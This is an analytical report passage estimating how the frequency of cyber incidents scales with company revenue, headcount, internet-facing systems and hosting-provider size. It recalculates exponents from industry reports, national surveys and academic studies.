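The 2020 edition includes a population with a known denominator, the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. The Cyentia Institute counted public incidents at these companies over about a decade and found that more than 60% had at least one. In an average 12-month window the share was about 25%. It differed greatly within the list:

| Rank by revenue | Annual incident probability | Chance of four or more incidents |
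|---|---|---|
| 1 to 250 | 45.5% | 1 in 5 |
| 251 to 500 | 25.4% | 1 in 15 |
| 501 to 750 | 16.7% | 1 in 32 |
| 751 to 1,000 | 10.5% | 1 in 55 |

The largest company on the list has about 250 times the revenue of the smallest, but the Cyentia Institute doesn't give typical revenues for the four groups. If we assume that a typical company in the top group has ten times the revenue of one in the bottom group, the probabilities give an exponent of 0.64. If we also assume that incidents are independent and convert the probabilities to rates, the exponent is 0.74 (own calculation).

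Even this estimate is too low, because the largest companies have more repeat incidents than the conversion assumes. Adding the published chances of having at least one, two, three, four and five incidents gives the average number per company, not counting any beyond the fifth. That average is 1.4 a year in the top group and 0.20 in the bottom group, a ratio of 6.9 and an exponent of 0.84 (own calculation). With a revenue ratio of 20 instead of 10, the three exponents would be 0.49, 0.57 and 0.65.

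Another weakness is that the Cyentia Institute used the 2019 list for the whole period. Some companies on that list had been much smaller in 2010, and others that had once been large had shrunk or disappeared by 2019. Such errors usually pull β towards zero. However, reporting bias should be weaker within the Fortune 1000 than across the whole economy, because incidents at prominent companies are more likely to become public than those at smaller firms.

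### Tenfold revenue, tenfold frequency?

The Cyentia Institute reports that the annual probability of an incident rises with revenue among American firms as a whole. It is 0.06% for firms with $1 million to $10 million in revenue, then 0.39%, 2.31%, 11.65% and 25.51% in successive tiers, and 89.32% for firms with more than $100 billion. These figures come from a chart and agree with the accompanying table, but the main text gives 9.6%, 22.6% and just over 75% for the three highest tiers. Claims Journal repeated the main text's figures.

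The Cyentia Institute's figures show incident frequency growing more slowly than revenue, although the institute concludes that each tenfold increase in revenue brings roughly a tenfold increase in frequency (a β of about 1). After conversion to rates, the five steps between revenue tiers multiply the frequency by 6.5, 6.0, 5.3, 2.4 and 7.6 (own calculation). Between the $10–100 million tier and the $10–100 billion tier, the rates imply a β of 0.63. Adding up the published chances of one to five incidents, as for the Fortune 1000, gives 0.69. Both values fall between the 0.84 and 0.52 from the start and end of the 2025 series, as one would expect of an average over 2009 to 2019.

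In a footnote, the Cyentia Institute acknowledges that large firms might not have more breaches, only breaches that are far more likely to become public. The true β would then be zero, and the whole exponent would be due to reporting bias. For this to be the case, incidents in the higher of the two tiers would have to be about 75 times as likely to become public as those in the lower one (own calculation). Public records alone can't rule this out, but insurance claims provide a separate test.

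### Listed companies

Researchers studying listed companies know the total number of firms and can compare firms that differ in size but are otherwise similar. *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list to identify 307 attacks between 2005 and 2017 on 224 companies listed on the main American stock exchanges. It counted only attacks in which outsiders stole personal information by hacking or malware, leaving out lost laptops, accidental disclosures and thefts by insiders. This definition is closer to the deliberate theft of a file than the Cyentia Institute's is.

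The attacks occurred in 259 company-years, and another 54,717 company-years had none, so the annual probability of an incident was 0.47%. Median total assets were $10.3 billion for the attacked companies and $0.78 billion for the others. Fortune 500 members made up 52% of the attacked companies and 11% of the others. These shares imply an annual probability of about 2.2% for Fortune 500 members, nearly nine times the roughly 0.25% for other listed companies (own calculation).

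To separate size from other characteristics, Kamiya and colleagues used a probit regression, which adds up the effects of the predictors and converts the total, z, into a probability with the cumulative normal distribution. In four versions, the coefficient on firm size, the natural logarithm of total assets, was between 0.165 and 0.241. It is not itself a scaling exponent. When attacks are rare, the conversion is

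β ≈ coefficient × φ(z) / Φ(z)

where φ is the height of the normal curve at z and Φ is the area below it, which equals the annual probability. At a probability of 0.47%, the ratio φ(z) / Φ(z) is about 2.9, so β is between 0.48 and 0.70 (own calculation). The ratio declines as attacks become more common. At 2.2%, the average for Fortune 500 members, it is 2.4, which gives a β of 0.39 to 0.57. The probit model therefore builds in an exponent that falls with size, whether or not the data show one.

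β would be 1 at the average probability if the coefficient were 0.34. Kamiya and colleagues report p-values instead of standard errors, but the p-values imply 95% confidence intervals that exclude 0.34 in three of the four versions (own calculation). The other version has the largest coefficient and also controls for whether the board has a risk committee. Companies with such a committee were less likely to be attacked, so if larger companies more often have one, controlling for it would increase the apparent effect of size. However, the difference could also be due to that version's smaller sample.

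These exponents understate the full effect of size, because the regressions separately include Fortune 500 membership. In the first version, membership multiplies the annual breach probability of an otherwise average company by 2.5. Spread over a thousandfold range of assets, this would add about 0.13 to β (own calculation). The regressions also hold profitability, stock market valuation and financial constraints constant, although some of these tend to change as a company grows. An exponent estimated from size alone could therefore be somewhat higher than the 0.6 that Wheatley and colleagues estimated for market value from similar public records.

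Kamiya and colleagues show the same coefficients in slides for the final version of the paper, published in 2021 as *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*. Of the 307 attacks, 144 were on unlisted subsidiaries but are counted as attacks on the listed parent, which may pull β towards 1.

Reporting bias should be smaller here than in the Cyentia Institute's data, because state notification laws cover thefts of personal information. Kamiya and colleagues searched the news for attacks in 2012 and found 18. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list already included 17 of them, and the other involved no loss of personal information. This shows that the list captures attacks that reached the news, but a news search can't find attacks that companies kept quiet. An American Enterprise Institute study of attacks from 1999 to January 2022, summarized by CFO Dive, found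 that many companies fail to report attacks despite securities rules, and that reporting becomes more likely under closer scrutiny from outside investors. Larger listed companies usually attract more scrutiny, so even these exponents are probably somewhat too high.

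## Number of employees and breach frequency

Governments ask samples of firms whether they had security incidents, so the answers include many incidents that never became public. Only 13% of the Canadian businesses that had an incident in 2023 reported any to the police, according to Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024). The samples also include firms without incidents, so researchers can calculate the share of firms that had one. But respondents can only report what they noticed and remember, and each country defines an incident differently.

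### Prevalence by size class

The table compares three national surveys. The British figures are DSIT's latest and come from interviews between August and December 2025 about the previous 12 months. The Canadian figures, from Statistics Canada's *About one-fifth of Canadian businesses were impacted by cyber security incidents*, cover 2019 and exclude firms with fewer than ten employees. The Dutch figures, from Statistics Netherlands' *Fewer cyber incidents among businesses, large enterprises more resilient*, cover 2024 and exclude one-person firms.

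| Employees | UK: any breach or attack | UK: cyber crime | Canada: incident with an impact | Netherlands: external attack with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 42% | 17% | – | 3% |
| 10 to 49 | 46% | 24% | 18% | 6% |
| 50 to 249 | 65% | 41% | 29% | 8% |
| 250 or more | 69% | 48% | 43% | 16% |
| β between 10–49 and 250 or more | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The last row is an own calculation. It converts each share to a rate and assumes that a typical firm has 20 employees in the 10–49 class and 1,000 in the top class. For the Netherlands:

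rate with 20 employees = −ln(1 − 0.06) = 0.062

rate with 1,000 employees = −ln(1 − 0.16) = 0.174

β = log(0.174 / 0.062) / log(1,000 / 20) = 0.26

If the calculation starts from the smallest Dutch firms instead, and assumes they have four employees, β is 0.32. The assumed headcounts affect this estimate only moderately. β would be 0.36 if the typical large firm had 500 employees, and 0.28 if it had 2,000. Rounding matters about as much. The 3% for the smallest firms is the sum of two rounded numbers, so the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 4%, which puts β between 0.26 and 0.39.

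All of these exponents are well below the 0.52 that public records gave for revenue in 2024. If revenue grows in proportion to headcount, the two size measures should have the same exponent. Reporting bias in the public records could explain a difference of about 0.25, but the surveys also count different incidents and group firms with 300 employees together with firms with 300,000.

The Dutch exponent has barely changed over time. In 2016, the shares were 9%, 18%, 29% and 39%, which gives an exponent of 0.30 between the smallest and largest classes. Incidents were more than twice as common in every class in 2016 as in 2024. In Canada, the share of large businesses with an incident fell from 43% in 2019 to 30% in 2023, while the share of all businesses fell from 21% to 16%. When these shares are converted to rates, the rate for large businesses fell from 2.4 to 2.0 times the overall rate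 (own calculation). Neither country had a decline as steep as the one in the revenue data, where β fell from 0.84 to 0.52 over 15 years. This weakly supports the view that changes in public reporting caused part of that decline.

### What counts as an incident

The British figures for breaches and attacks include accidents and failed attempts. Most of the incidents are phishing, which DSIT defines as staff receiving fraudulent emails or being directed to fraudulent websites. Phishing affected 38% of businesses, and 51% of those with any breach or attack had only phishing. A large company almost certainly receives such emails, and one told DSIT that it blocked more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week. If a company of that size answers "no", the respondent probably didn't know about the attempts or didn't count them. The yes-or-no question also treats a company with one attempt the same as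 a company with 50,000. The low exponent of 0.16 is therefore a poor guide to how the number of attempts grows with company size.

DSIT applies a stricter test for cyber crime. A phishing email counts only if someone engaged with it, for instance by opening an attachment, or if the sender specifically targeted that organization or person. Under this test, the exponent rises to 0.22. Statistics Canada asks only about incidents that affected the business. Statistics Netherlands' *Cyber incidents caused by attacks from outside* counts only outside attacks that made systems fail, destroyed or corrupted data, or disclosed data. The Canadian and Dutch definitions produce very different shares but almost the same exponent.

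Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, collects similar figures from all member states, but it also counts equipment faults. In 2023, hardware or software failures made computer services unavailable at 18.0% of EU enterprises, while staff mistakes exposed confidential data at 1.2%, according to EU Reporter. The EU total therefore mainly measures how reliable firms' computers are. The Dutch series is more useful here because it isolates external attacks.

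### Whether large firms only notice more

DSIT warns that small firms may report fewer incidents because their monitoring is less sophisticated. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* cites an IBM survey in which the average data breach took more than 200 days to detect, so a firm may also not yet know about some of the past year's breaches when interviewed.

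Large firms are better equipped to notice breaches. In the Netherlands, 86% of firms with 250 or more employees had at least ten of the twelve security precautions that Statistics Netherlands asked about, compared with 13% of firms with fewer than ten employees. In Britain, 76% of large businesses and 21% of micro businesses had a formal plan for responding to incidents.

Statistics Netherlands separates incidents that cost the firm money from those that did not, which allows a partial check on whether large firms' higher figures come mainly from logging minor incidents that small firms miss. If they do, the exponent should be lower for costly incidents, which a firm is less likely to overlook. In 2016, when incidents were common enough for rounding to matter little, 4% of the smallest firms and 19% of the largest had a costly incident. That gives an exponent of 0.30, the same as for all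 incidents (own calculation). The check isn't conclusive, since a large firm has more ways to incur a cost from the same attack.

Better detection at large firms makes these exponents too high, and repeat incidents can make them too low. Even allowing for repeats, the Dutch survey makes proportional growth (an exponent of 1) very unlikely for attacks with consequences. Under proportional growth, a firm with 1,000 employees would have 250 times as many incidents as one with four, or about 7.6 a year. Only 16% of large firms had any, so those firms would have to average 48 a year, each causing an outage, lost data or a disclosure. With an exponent of 0.5, they would average three, which is plausible (own calculation). The survey therefore can't distinguish an exponent of 0.3 from one of 0.5.

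### Large firms compared with otherwise similar small ones

Besides having more employees than small firms, large firms use more technology, belong to different industries and employ security staff. To separate these influences, Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj (2026), in *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*, used logistic regression to relate more than 50 firm characteristics to whether a firm had an incident. Their data combine two Statistics Canada surveys for 2021, one on digital technology and one on cyber security, and cover 8,377 firms, weighted to represent about 180,000.

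With the other characteristics held constant, large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely than small ones to have had an incident. Medium firms were 0.7 points more likely, a difference that is not statistically significant. The reported p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.5 to 11 points for large firms and −3 to 5 points for medium ones (own calculation).

The unadjusted gap is much wider. Statistics Canada's published figures imply that 37% of large businesses had an incident in 2021, compared with 18% of all businesses, a difference of 19 points. The other characteristics in the regression account for more than two-thirds of that gap. If 17% of small firms had an incident, an extra 5.7 points corresponds to a β of about 0.08, using the same assumed headcounts as before. With that β, the incident rate for medium firms would be about two points higher than for small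 ones, well within the confidence interval (own calculation). The results are therefore consistent with a smooth, very slow increase in risk, without a jump at 250 employees.

Whether 0.08 is a better estimate than 0.27 depends on why the other characteristics are associated with incidents. Firms that stored confidential data in the cloud were 6.7 points more likely to have had an incident, a larger difference than for large firms. If firms move more data to the cloud as they grow, holding cloud use constant removes part of the real effect of growth. Firms with one or two security employees were 7.4 points more likely to report an incident than firms with none (p = 0.07), while firms with three or more were less than one point more likely. Security employees probably don't cause incidents, but they may detect ones that other firms miss, or firms may hire them after an attack. Holding their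 number constant could then remove some of the detection bias, so the exponent for growth itself probably lies between the two values.

Even the 5.7-point difference is weak evidence. Jasiak and colleagues used the Lasso, a method that shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, and it dropped both the medium and large size classes. The difference for large firms appeared only after they corrected for this shrinkage, with a p-value of 0.03. With more than 50 predictors, two or three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

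### Employees and revenue in one regression

Headcount and revenue usually rise together, so a regression that includes both divides the effect of size between them. With E for employees and R for revenue, the power law becomes

λ = c × E^a × R^b

Here a is the effect of having more staff at the same revenue, as in a comparison between a supermarket chain and an oil trader. A firm that doubles both its staff and its revenue multiplies its incident rate by 2^(a+b), so its scaling exponent is a + b, which a alone would usually understate.

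The split could also vary by type of incident, since email fraud depends more on staff than an attack on a web server does. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) used Poisson regressions on each company's yearly number of loss events to find out which company characteristics explain how often losses occur, and whether those characteristics differ between categories of cyber risk. The regressions included a smooth curve for changes over time.

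Malavasi and colleagues took their data from Advisen, whose database the Cyentia Institute also used in 2020. The database held 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020 at 49,495 organizations, but they could use only the 3,792 events with a known monetary loss and complete company data, including revenue and number of employees. Companies enter this sample through a recorded loss, so the regression exponents would tend to be too low, for the same reason as the Cyentia Institute's figures for past victims. Loss amounts are also more likely to become known when a company is large enough to publish detailed accounts or attract lawsuits, which could distort the estimates further.

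### More people to deceive

Each additional employee is another person an attacker can trick. Suppose every employee has a 0.1% chance of falling for a given phishing campaign, independently of the others. The expected number of victims is then proportional to headcount. With n employees, the chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 1% for 10 employees, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

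DSIT's figures by type of incident allow a rough comparison of this route with others. The exponents in the table are this report's own calculations. They assume 1,000 employees for a large business and five for a typical one. The figure of five was chosen because 81% of British businesses are micro businesses, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*.

| Type of breach or attack | All businesses | Large businesses | β |
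|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 38% | 63% | 0.14 |
| Impersonation of the organization or its staff | 12% | 47% | 0.30 |
| Viruses, spyware or other malware | 7% | 23% | 0.24 |
| Ransomware | 1% | 7% | 0.37 |
| Unauthorized access by staff, even if accidental | 1% | 6% | 0.34 |
| Unauthorized access by outsiders | 1% | 3% | 0.21 |

Impersonation rises faster with organization size than phishing in general. This may be because it takes more preparation, which attackers reserve for targets with more to steal. One large travel company told DSIT that it nearly lost half a million pounds to fraudulent phone calls from criminals who had spent 12 months researching one person. Headcount may also matter directly, since employees of a large firm often deal with colleagues they have never met. But criminals also impersonate well-known companies to deceive outsiders, which depends more on a company's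 reputation than on its headcount.

Targeted fraud, however, can succeed against a company with few employees. The Canadian Press' *Fewer break-ins, more con jobs* (2026) describes an eight-person electrical contractor that lost $36,070. Fraudsters joined an existing email conversation with a supplier, using an address with one extra letter, and persuaded one of the owners to redirect five payments. They only had to deceive the person who paid the bills. Most companies have few people in that role, and the number doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to headcount.

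Among Canadian businesses that had an incident, the share that experienced scams or fraud rose from 44% in 2021 to 55% in 2025, while the share that experienced ransomware fell from 13% in 2023 to 8%. Ali Dehghantanha, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Guelph, told The Canadian Press that AI makes it easier for professional hackers to target small businesses that were previously not worth their time. If he is right, β for fraud should fall.

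### More people with access

Employees can also misuse their access or expose data by mistake. In DSIT's survey, 6% of large, 3% of medium and 1% of all businesses reported that staff had accessed files or networks without authorization. The exponent of 0.34 is among the highest in the table, but it is far below 1, which would be proportional growth.

Even this figure may exaggerate the effect of headcount. Access can be unauthorized only if the firm has restricted it, and in a firm of four people everyone may be allowed to open everything. A large firm has more restrictions to break and more software that records violations. But restrictions also limit how many people can do serious damage. In Britain, 73% of all businesses restrict administrator rights, so the number of employees with wide access can grow more slowly than the workforce.

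Insiders account for few incidents. Statistics Canada reports that 5% of Canadian businesses that had an incident in 2021 named internal parties as perpetrators. But malicious insiders may be harder to identify than outside attackers because they use legitimate accounts.

The estimates for rare incidents are imprecise. DSIT interviewed 155 large businesses, so 6% is about nine firms. The 1% for all businesses could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding, and this alone means the exponent for unauthorized access by staff could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.47 (own calculation). Such figures can also change considerably from year to year. The share of large businesses that experienced cyber crime other than phishing was 16% in 2023/24, 15% in 2024/25 and 6% in 2025/26, while the share of all businesses stayed at 3% or 4%, giving exponents of 0.33, 0.26 and 0.13 (own calculation).

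Among businesses that had a breach or attack, 3% of large ones reported theft of assets, trade secrets or intellectual property, compared with less than 0.5% overall. It was the only harmful outcome that large businesses reported more often than others did. Multiplying these figures by the share of firms with any breach or attack gives about 2% of all large businesses and at most 0.2% of businesses generally, which implies an exponent of at least about 0.4 (own calculation). That exponent is higher than for any other incident in DSIT's data, but it is uncertain because it rests on the answers of about three large firms.

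## Internet-facing machines and breach frequency

An internet-facing machine is one that outsiders can connect to, such as a web server, a mail server or the gateway staff use to log in from home. Researchers can count these machines by scanning internet addresses, without the company's cooperation. This count comes closer than the other usual size measures to the number of places where an attacker can try to break in, but it leaves out laptops, phones and internal servers.

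### Breaches by number of systems

The most direct evidence comes from RiskRecon's *Risk Insights from 10 Years of Breach Event Monitoring of 109,000 Companies* (2023). RiskRecon, a Mastercard company, scans companies' internet-facing systems and rates their security. It chose companies with which its customers had particularly high-risk relationships, then searched news reports, regulatory filings and the dark web for breaches from 2012 to 2021. It found 8,892 breaches at 6,015 companies. The sample includes companies without a breach, so the denominator for breach rates is known, unlike in the Cyentia Institute's figures for past victims.

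The table compares the smallest and largest companies. RiskRecon reports the 1.28 for the largest and says it is 64 times the figure for the smallest. The 0.02 and the last column were calculated for this report.

| Internet-facing systems | Share of companies | Breaches per company in ten years | Breaches per 1,000 systems in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 45% | 0.02 | at least 2 |
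| More than 5,000 | 1% | 1.28 | less than 0.26 |

A company in the second group has more than 500 times as many systems as one in the first, so (own calculation)

β < log 64 / log 500 = 0.67

This is an upper limit because in most pairs of companies from the two groups, the large company has much more than 500 times as many systems as the small one. If a typical small company has 4 systems and a typical large one has 15,000, β is 0.51. The limit is close to the β of 0.63 to 0.69 estimated from public breaches between 2009 and 2019, using revenue as the measure of size.

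Breaches per 1,000 systems fall steadily as companies get larger, as they would whenever β is below 1, whatever the reason. RiskRecon concludes that large companies are "comparatively very good at protecting systems", but concedes that smaller companies may not report breaches as well as larger ones. If breaches at the largest companies were five times as likely to become public, β would be at most 0.41 after correcting for this (own calculation). The choice of companies, on the other hand, may have lowered β. A supplier with six servers that RiskRecon's customers consider high-risk probably holds more sensitive data than most firms of its size, so small companies in this sample may have more breaches than small companies in general.

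Many of the breaches did not start at an internet-facing machine. Insiders caused 21% of all the breaches, mostly by mistake, and business partners caused another 9%. The number of systems is therefore partly a proxy for staff and revenue, which tend to grow along with it. The exponent describes how large companies differ from small ones, but doesn't show what would happen if a company added machines and changed nothing else.

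The link between breach frequency and a company's own machines may also be weakening. Mastercard's *Lessons learned* extends the count to 14,413 public breaches through 2023 and reports that breaches through vendors had recently outnumbered direct attacks for the first time, by nearly three to one. A company's exposure to vendor breaches depends more on how many vendors it uses than on how many servers it runs.

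### Sixty-four times or 21 times

RiskRecon also writes that companies with more than 5,000 systems had 21 times as many breaches as those with 10 or fewer, but doesn't explain why this differs from the figure of 64. The most likely explanation is that 21 is the ratio between the shares of companies that had at least one breach, while 64 is the ratio between the average numbers of breaches.

The numbers are consistent with this reading. In the smallest group, nearly every company with a breach would have had only one, so an average of 0.02 means that just under 2% had any. A share 21 times as high in the largest group would be about 40%, and those companies would need to average about 3.2 breaches each to bring the group's average to 1.28 (own calculation). This is plausible for very large organizations. In the whole sample, 22% of the organizations with a breach had more than one. The ten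 with the most breaches were four Western governments, three healthcare organizations, two social media companies and a software company.

If that is right, breaches among the largest companies are heavily concentrated. If all of these companies had the same breach rate and breaches arrived independently, 72% would have had at least one in ten years. Converting the shares to rates gives a ratio of about 27 and an exponent β of at most 0.53, compared with 0.67 from the average counts (own calculation). The figure of 21 is the better guide for a loss that can happen only once, such as the theft of a single secret.

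### Weaknesses per machine

Larger companies appear to have fewer weaknesses per machine. Cyentia's *Internet Risk Surface Report* used RiskRecon's scans of more than five million internet-facing machines at 18,000 organizations and found security flaws visible from outside, such as outdated software, at twice the rate in smaller firms as in larger ones. That difference could explain only part of the gap in breaches, because the smallest companies in RiskRecon's study had at least eight times as many breaches per system as the largest.

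It is hard to decide which machines belong to a company. In the same scans, about 65% of the internet-facing assets that Cyentia attributed to organizations were on infrastructure that someone else owned, such as a cloud provider. A count of the addresses registered to a company would miss most of these assets. If small companies put a larger share of their systems in the cloud than large ones do, such a count would overstate the difference in size between small and large companies and make β look too low.

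The more machines a firm has, the more likely it is that at least one has a rare weakness. According to Cyentia's *Third-Party Security Signals*, 0.4% of internet-facing machines expose an unsafe service, such as a database that anyone can connect to, but 33% of firms have at least one such machine. If each machine independently had a 0.4% chance of exposing an unsafe service, a firm with 100 machines would have a 33% chance of at least one exposure, and a firm with 1,000 would have a 98% chance (own calculation).

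### Compromised sites at hosting providers

Hosting providers rent out server space for other people's websites. Their size is easier to measure, because public records show which addresses each provider holds and which sites run on them. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) identified 45,358 providers worldwide and counted the phishing sites on their servers in 2015. A phishing site imitates a bank or another trusted organization to steal passwords. The typical provider had no phishing sites, the average was 2.8 and the maximum was 11,455.

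Most phishing sites are hosted on hacked customer accounts, and a provider can host hundreds of them while its own systems remain secure. The regressions therefore measure how the number of compromised sites, rather than breaches of the provider, grows with the number of sites and servers available to attack. Each customer's site is to some extent a separate target with its own software and passwords, so an exponent close to 1 would not be surprising.

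The second Delft study concerns botnets, networks of hijacked computers that receive orders from control servers. *The Role of Hosting Providers in Fighting Command and Control Infrastructure* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Gañán and colleagues, 2017) covers 11,544 control-server domains collected from 2009 to 2016, all used by botnets involved in attacks on financial services. Most of the servers whose type was known had been hacked rather than rented by criminals.

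Both studies used Poisson regression with several measures of size, adding them one at a time. The coefficients refer to powers of ten, so they need dividing by 2.303. When a regression contains several size measures, β is the sum of their exponents, as with employees and revenue. For the fullest phishing model, the coefficients on assigned addresses, addresses that host sites, and hosted domains (site names such as example.com) give

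β = (−0.768 + 1.570 + 1.238) / 2.303 = 0.89

The table repeats this report's own calculation for the other models. Pseudo R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in counts that a model explains.

| Predictors in the regression | Phishing sites: β | Phishing sites: pseudo R² | Control servers: β | Control servers: pseudo R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned addresses | 0.52 | 0.22 | – | – |
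| + addresses that host sites | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| + hosted domains | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| + share of domains on shared addresses | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| + rule of law in the provider's country | – | – | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The phishing result also holds for a second list of phishing sites, from the security company Cyscon, which gives a β of 0.91 for the fullest model (own calculation).

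The published standard errors are tiny, but they probably don't account for over-dispersion, which is considerable in both datasets. Enlarging them to account for it, and assuming the least favourable correlation between the coefficients, gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.82 to 0.95 for phishing sites and 0.60 to 1.00 for control servers (own calculation). The number of phishing sites therefore grows slightly less than proportionally with provider size, and the number of control servers probably does too.

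Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues compare the published coefficient on assigned addresses, 1.186, with a value of 1 for proportional growth. They overlook the conversion from powers of ten, which makes 2.303 the correct value for proportional growth, so growth on this measure is far below proportional.

### How one dataset gives two exponents

The β of 0.52 and the β of 0.89 come from the same providers and the same phishing sites. They differ because many assigned addresses don't host websites. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found that the providers with the most assigned addresses were mostly broadband companies, which give nearly all of their addresses to home and business connections and host few websites. A phishing site needs a web server, so the addresses used for those connections add almost nothing to the number of places where one can appear.

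Suppose, for example, that the number of phishing sites grows as the 0.9 power of the number of addresses that host websites. A small web host uses all of its 10,000 addresses for websites and has 50 phishing sites. A large web host uses all of its million addresses for websites, so it has 50 × 100^0.9, or about 3,150. A broadband company also has a million addresses but uses only 10,000 of them for websites, so it has 50 phishing sites, like the small host. The two companies with a million addresses average about 1,600 phishing sites, 32 times as many as the small host. Estimating β from assigned addresses therefore gives log 32 / log 100, or about 0.75, although the true exponent is 0.9.

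When a measure of size matches exposure poorly, it often exaggerates exposure most for the companies it ranks as largest. In the Delft data, the gap between 0.52 and 0.89 is what one would see if exposure to phishing grew as the 0.58 power of assigned addresses. A provider with a hundred times as many assigned addresses would then have only about 15 times as much exposure (own calculation). This mismatch is why assigned addresses have a negative coefficient once the regression includes the other two measures. If two providers have the same number of sites and hosting addresses, the one with ten times as many assigned addresses has about half as many phishing sites because it is more likely to be a broadband company, not because the extra addresses protect it.

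The same problem may affect RiskRecon's figures. A large company's internet-facing systems may be mostly marketing pages and test servers, while a small company's few systems include the one with its customer records. Counting systems would then overstate how much more attackers can gain from the large company, and some of the shortfall from 1 would come from how size is measured. Insurers face the same problem when they use address counts to predict claims.

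The combined exponent depends on how a provider grows. It is 0.89 when assigned addresses, hosting addresses and domains all increase by the same factor. If only hosting addresses and domains increase, because the provider puts more websites on addresses it already holds but had not used for hosting, the exponent is 1.22. If the provider only adds domains to addresses that already host sites, it is 0.54 (own calculation). These figures come from comparing different providers, so they may not predict what happens to one provider over time.

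### What security effort adds

Size explains most of the differences between providers in both phishing sites and control servers. The four measures of size and business type in the fullest phishing model account for 84% of the variation in phishing sites, and size accounts for about 71% of that in control servers. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues also tested whether criminals prefer providers that are slow to shut control servers down, but adding the average time these servers stayed online raised the explained share by only one percentage point. They conclude that attackers spread their servers more or less at random across the hosting industry. If placement were perfectly random and the available servers were measured perfectly, β would be 1. The observed 0.80 means either that the largest providers attract somewhat fewer control servers than their share or that the size measures are imperfect.

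A high pseudo R² does not show that growth is proportional, because it would be high even with a β of 0.5 if the counts stayed close to the fitted curve. Nor does it show that security effort is unimportant. The providers range from a single domain to more than 40 million, and almost any difference in security looks small beside that. If large providers protect each site better than small ones do, the estimated effect of size includes that benefit.

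In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017) measured security effort more directly. They studied 1,259 providers of shared hosting, in which many customers' websites run on the same server and the provider controls most of the software. They sampled up to 500 websites from each provider, 442,684 in total, and checked 15 signs of security, such as encryption settings and up-to-date software. They reduced these signs to four scores using factor analysis, which groups features that tend to occur together. One score, web application security, mainly reflects whether the software for editing sites and managing accounts is up to date. The provider's identity explained 20% of the variation in this score between websites, so providers have some influence on it even when customers install the software themselves.

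A model that used only the number of shared addresses and the number of domains on them had a pseudo R² of 0.71 for both phishing sites and sites that spread malware. Adding the four security scores explained 19% of what size had left unexplained for phishing and 10% for malware, which raised the totals only to 0.76 and 0.74. Even so, the fitted model predicts that the tenth of providers with the best web application security would have less than a quarter as many phishing sites as the worst tenth at the same size.

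A fourfold difference adds so little to the explained variation because providers differ in size by much more. The largest provider in the sample had 33 million domains on shared servers, about 3,200 times the median. The same regressions imply that a provider with 4.3 times as many domains and addresses as another would have four times as many phishing sites (own calculation). RiskRecon found a larger gap among companies in general. Those with its worst security rating had nine times as many breaches as those with its best. If companies with more systems tend to get worse ratings, part of that gap reflects size.

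*Herding Vulnerable Cats* also gives the exponents closest to 1, at 0.95 for phishing and 0.89 for malware, and neither differs significantly from 1. This may be because its size measures count only servers and sites of the kind under study. Holding the four security scores constant raises the phishing exponent to 1.07, as one would expect if larger providers keep their software more up to date. But it lowers the malware exponent slightly, to 0.87, and both changes are well within the margin of error (own calculations). The data therefore give little support to the idea that better security explains why phishing and malware grow less than proportionally with the size of hosting providers.

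Some of what looks like poor security also reflects the kind of customers a provider has. In the phishing study, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues matched 105 randomly chosen providers with others of nearly the same size and business type, then collected more details on each pair. Phishing was more common at providers that hosted popular websites or many sites built with WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and less common at expensive providers. These factors and a few other characteristics explained 77% of the variation that size and business type did not. That estimate is fragile because only 82 observations had complete data and the regression also fitted a separate constant for each pair and each country.

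The total amount of abuse at a provider is therefore a poor guide to its conduct. Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg note in *Tickets to Hide* (2026) that statistical studies often trace the volume of abuse to exposure, such as the number of addresses and domains, and to the popularity of programs like WordPress, rather than to the provider's negligence. They had access to the seized records of a hosting company with a reputation for tolerating crime, and argue that even there, outside measurements alone would not have justified that reputation.

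### Infected machines inside companies

Security software on employees' computers records malware whether or not the company discloses it. *A Comparison of Systemic and Systematic Risks of Malware Encounters* (Dambra, Bilge and Balzarotti, 2022) examines whether the share of an organization's machines that encountered malware depends on how many machines it has. The study uses a year of records from 226 million Windows machines at 45,600 organizations, all customers of one security company. An encounter means that the software detected malware on a machine, whether or not the malware caused harm.

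About 12% of the machines had an encounter during 2018, and this share was almost uncorrelated with organization size (a correlation of 0.01). The correlation coefficient is a weak test here because a few organizations are enormous (the largest had 3.4 million machines), but the averages at each size also show only a weak relationship. Among machines active in every month of the year, the share was about 16% in organizations with fewer than 50 machines and about 23% in larger ones, with almost no trend above 50. The number of affected machines therefore grows roughly in proportion to the total, with a β of about 1. If typical organizations in the two groups had 20 and 1,000 machines, β would be 1.09 (own calculation).

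*Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019) cites figures for a multinational with 85,000 machines, 15% of which encountered malware in four months. That is nearly 13,000 machines, or more than 100 a day (own calculation). Hardly any of these encounters can have led to a breach of the kind RiskRecon counts, since the largest companies in its data averaged about one public breach in eight years.

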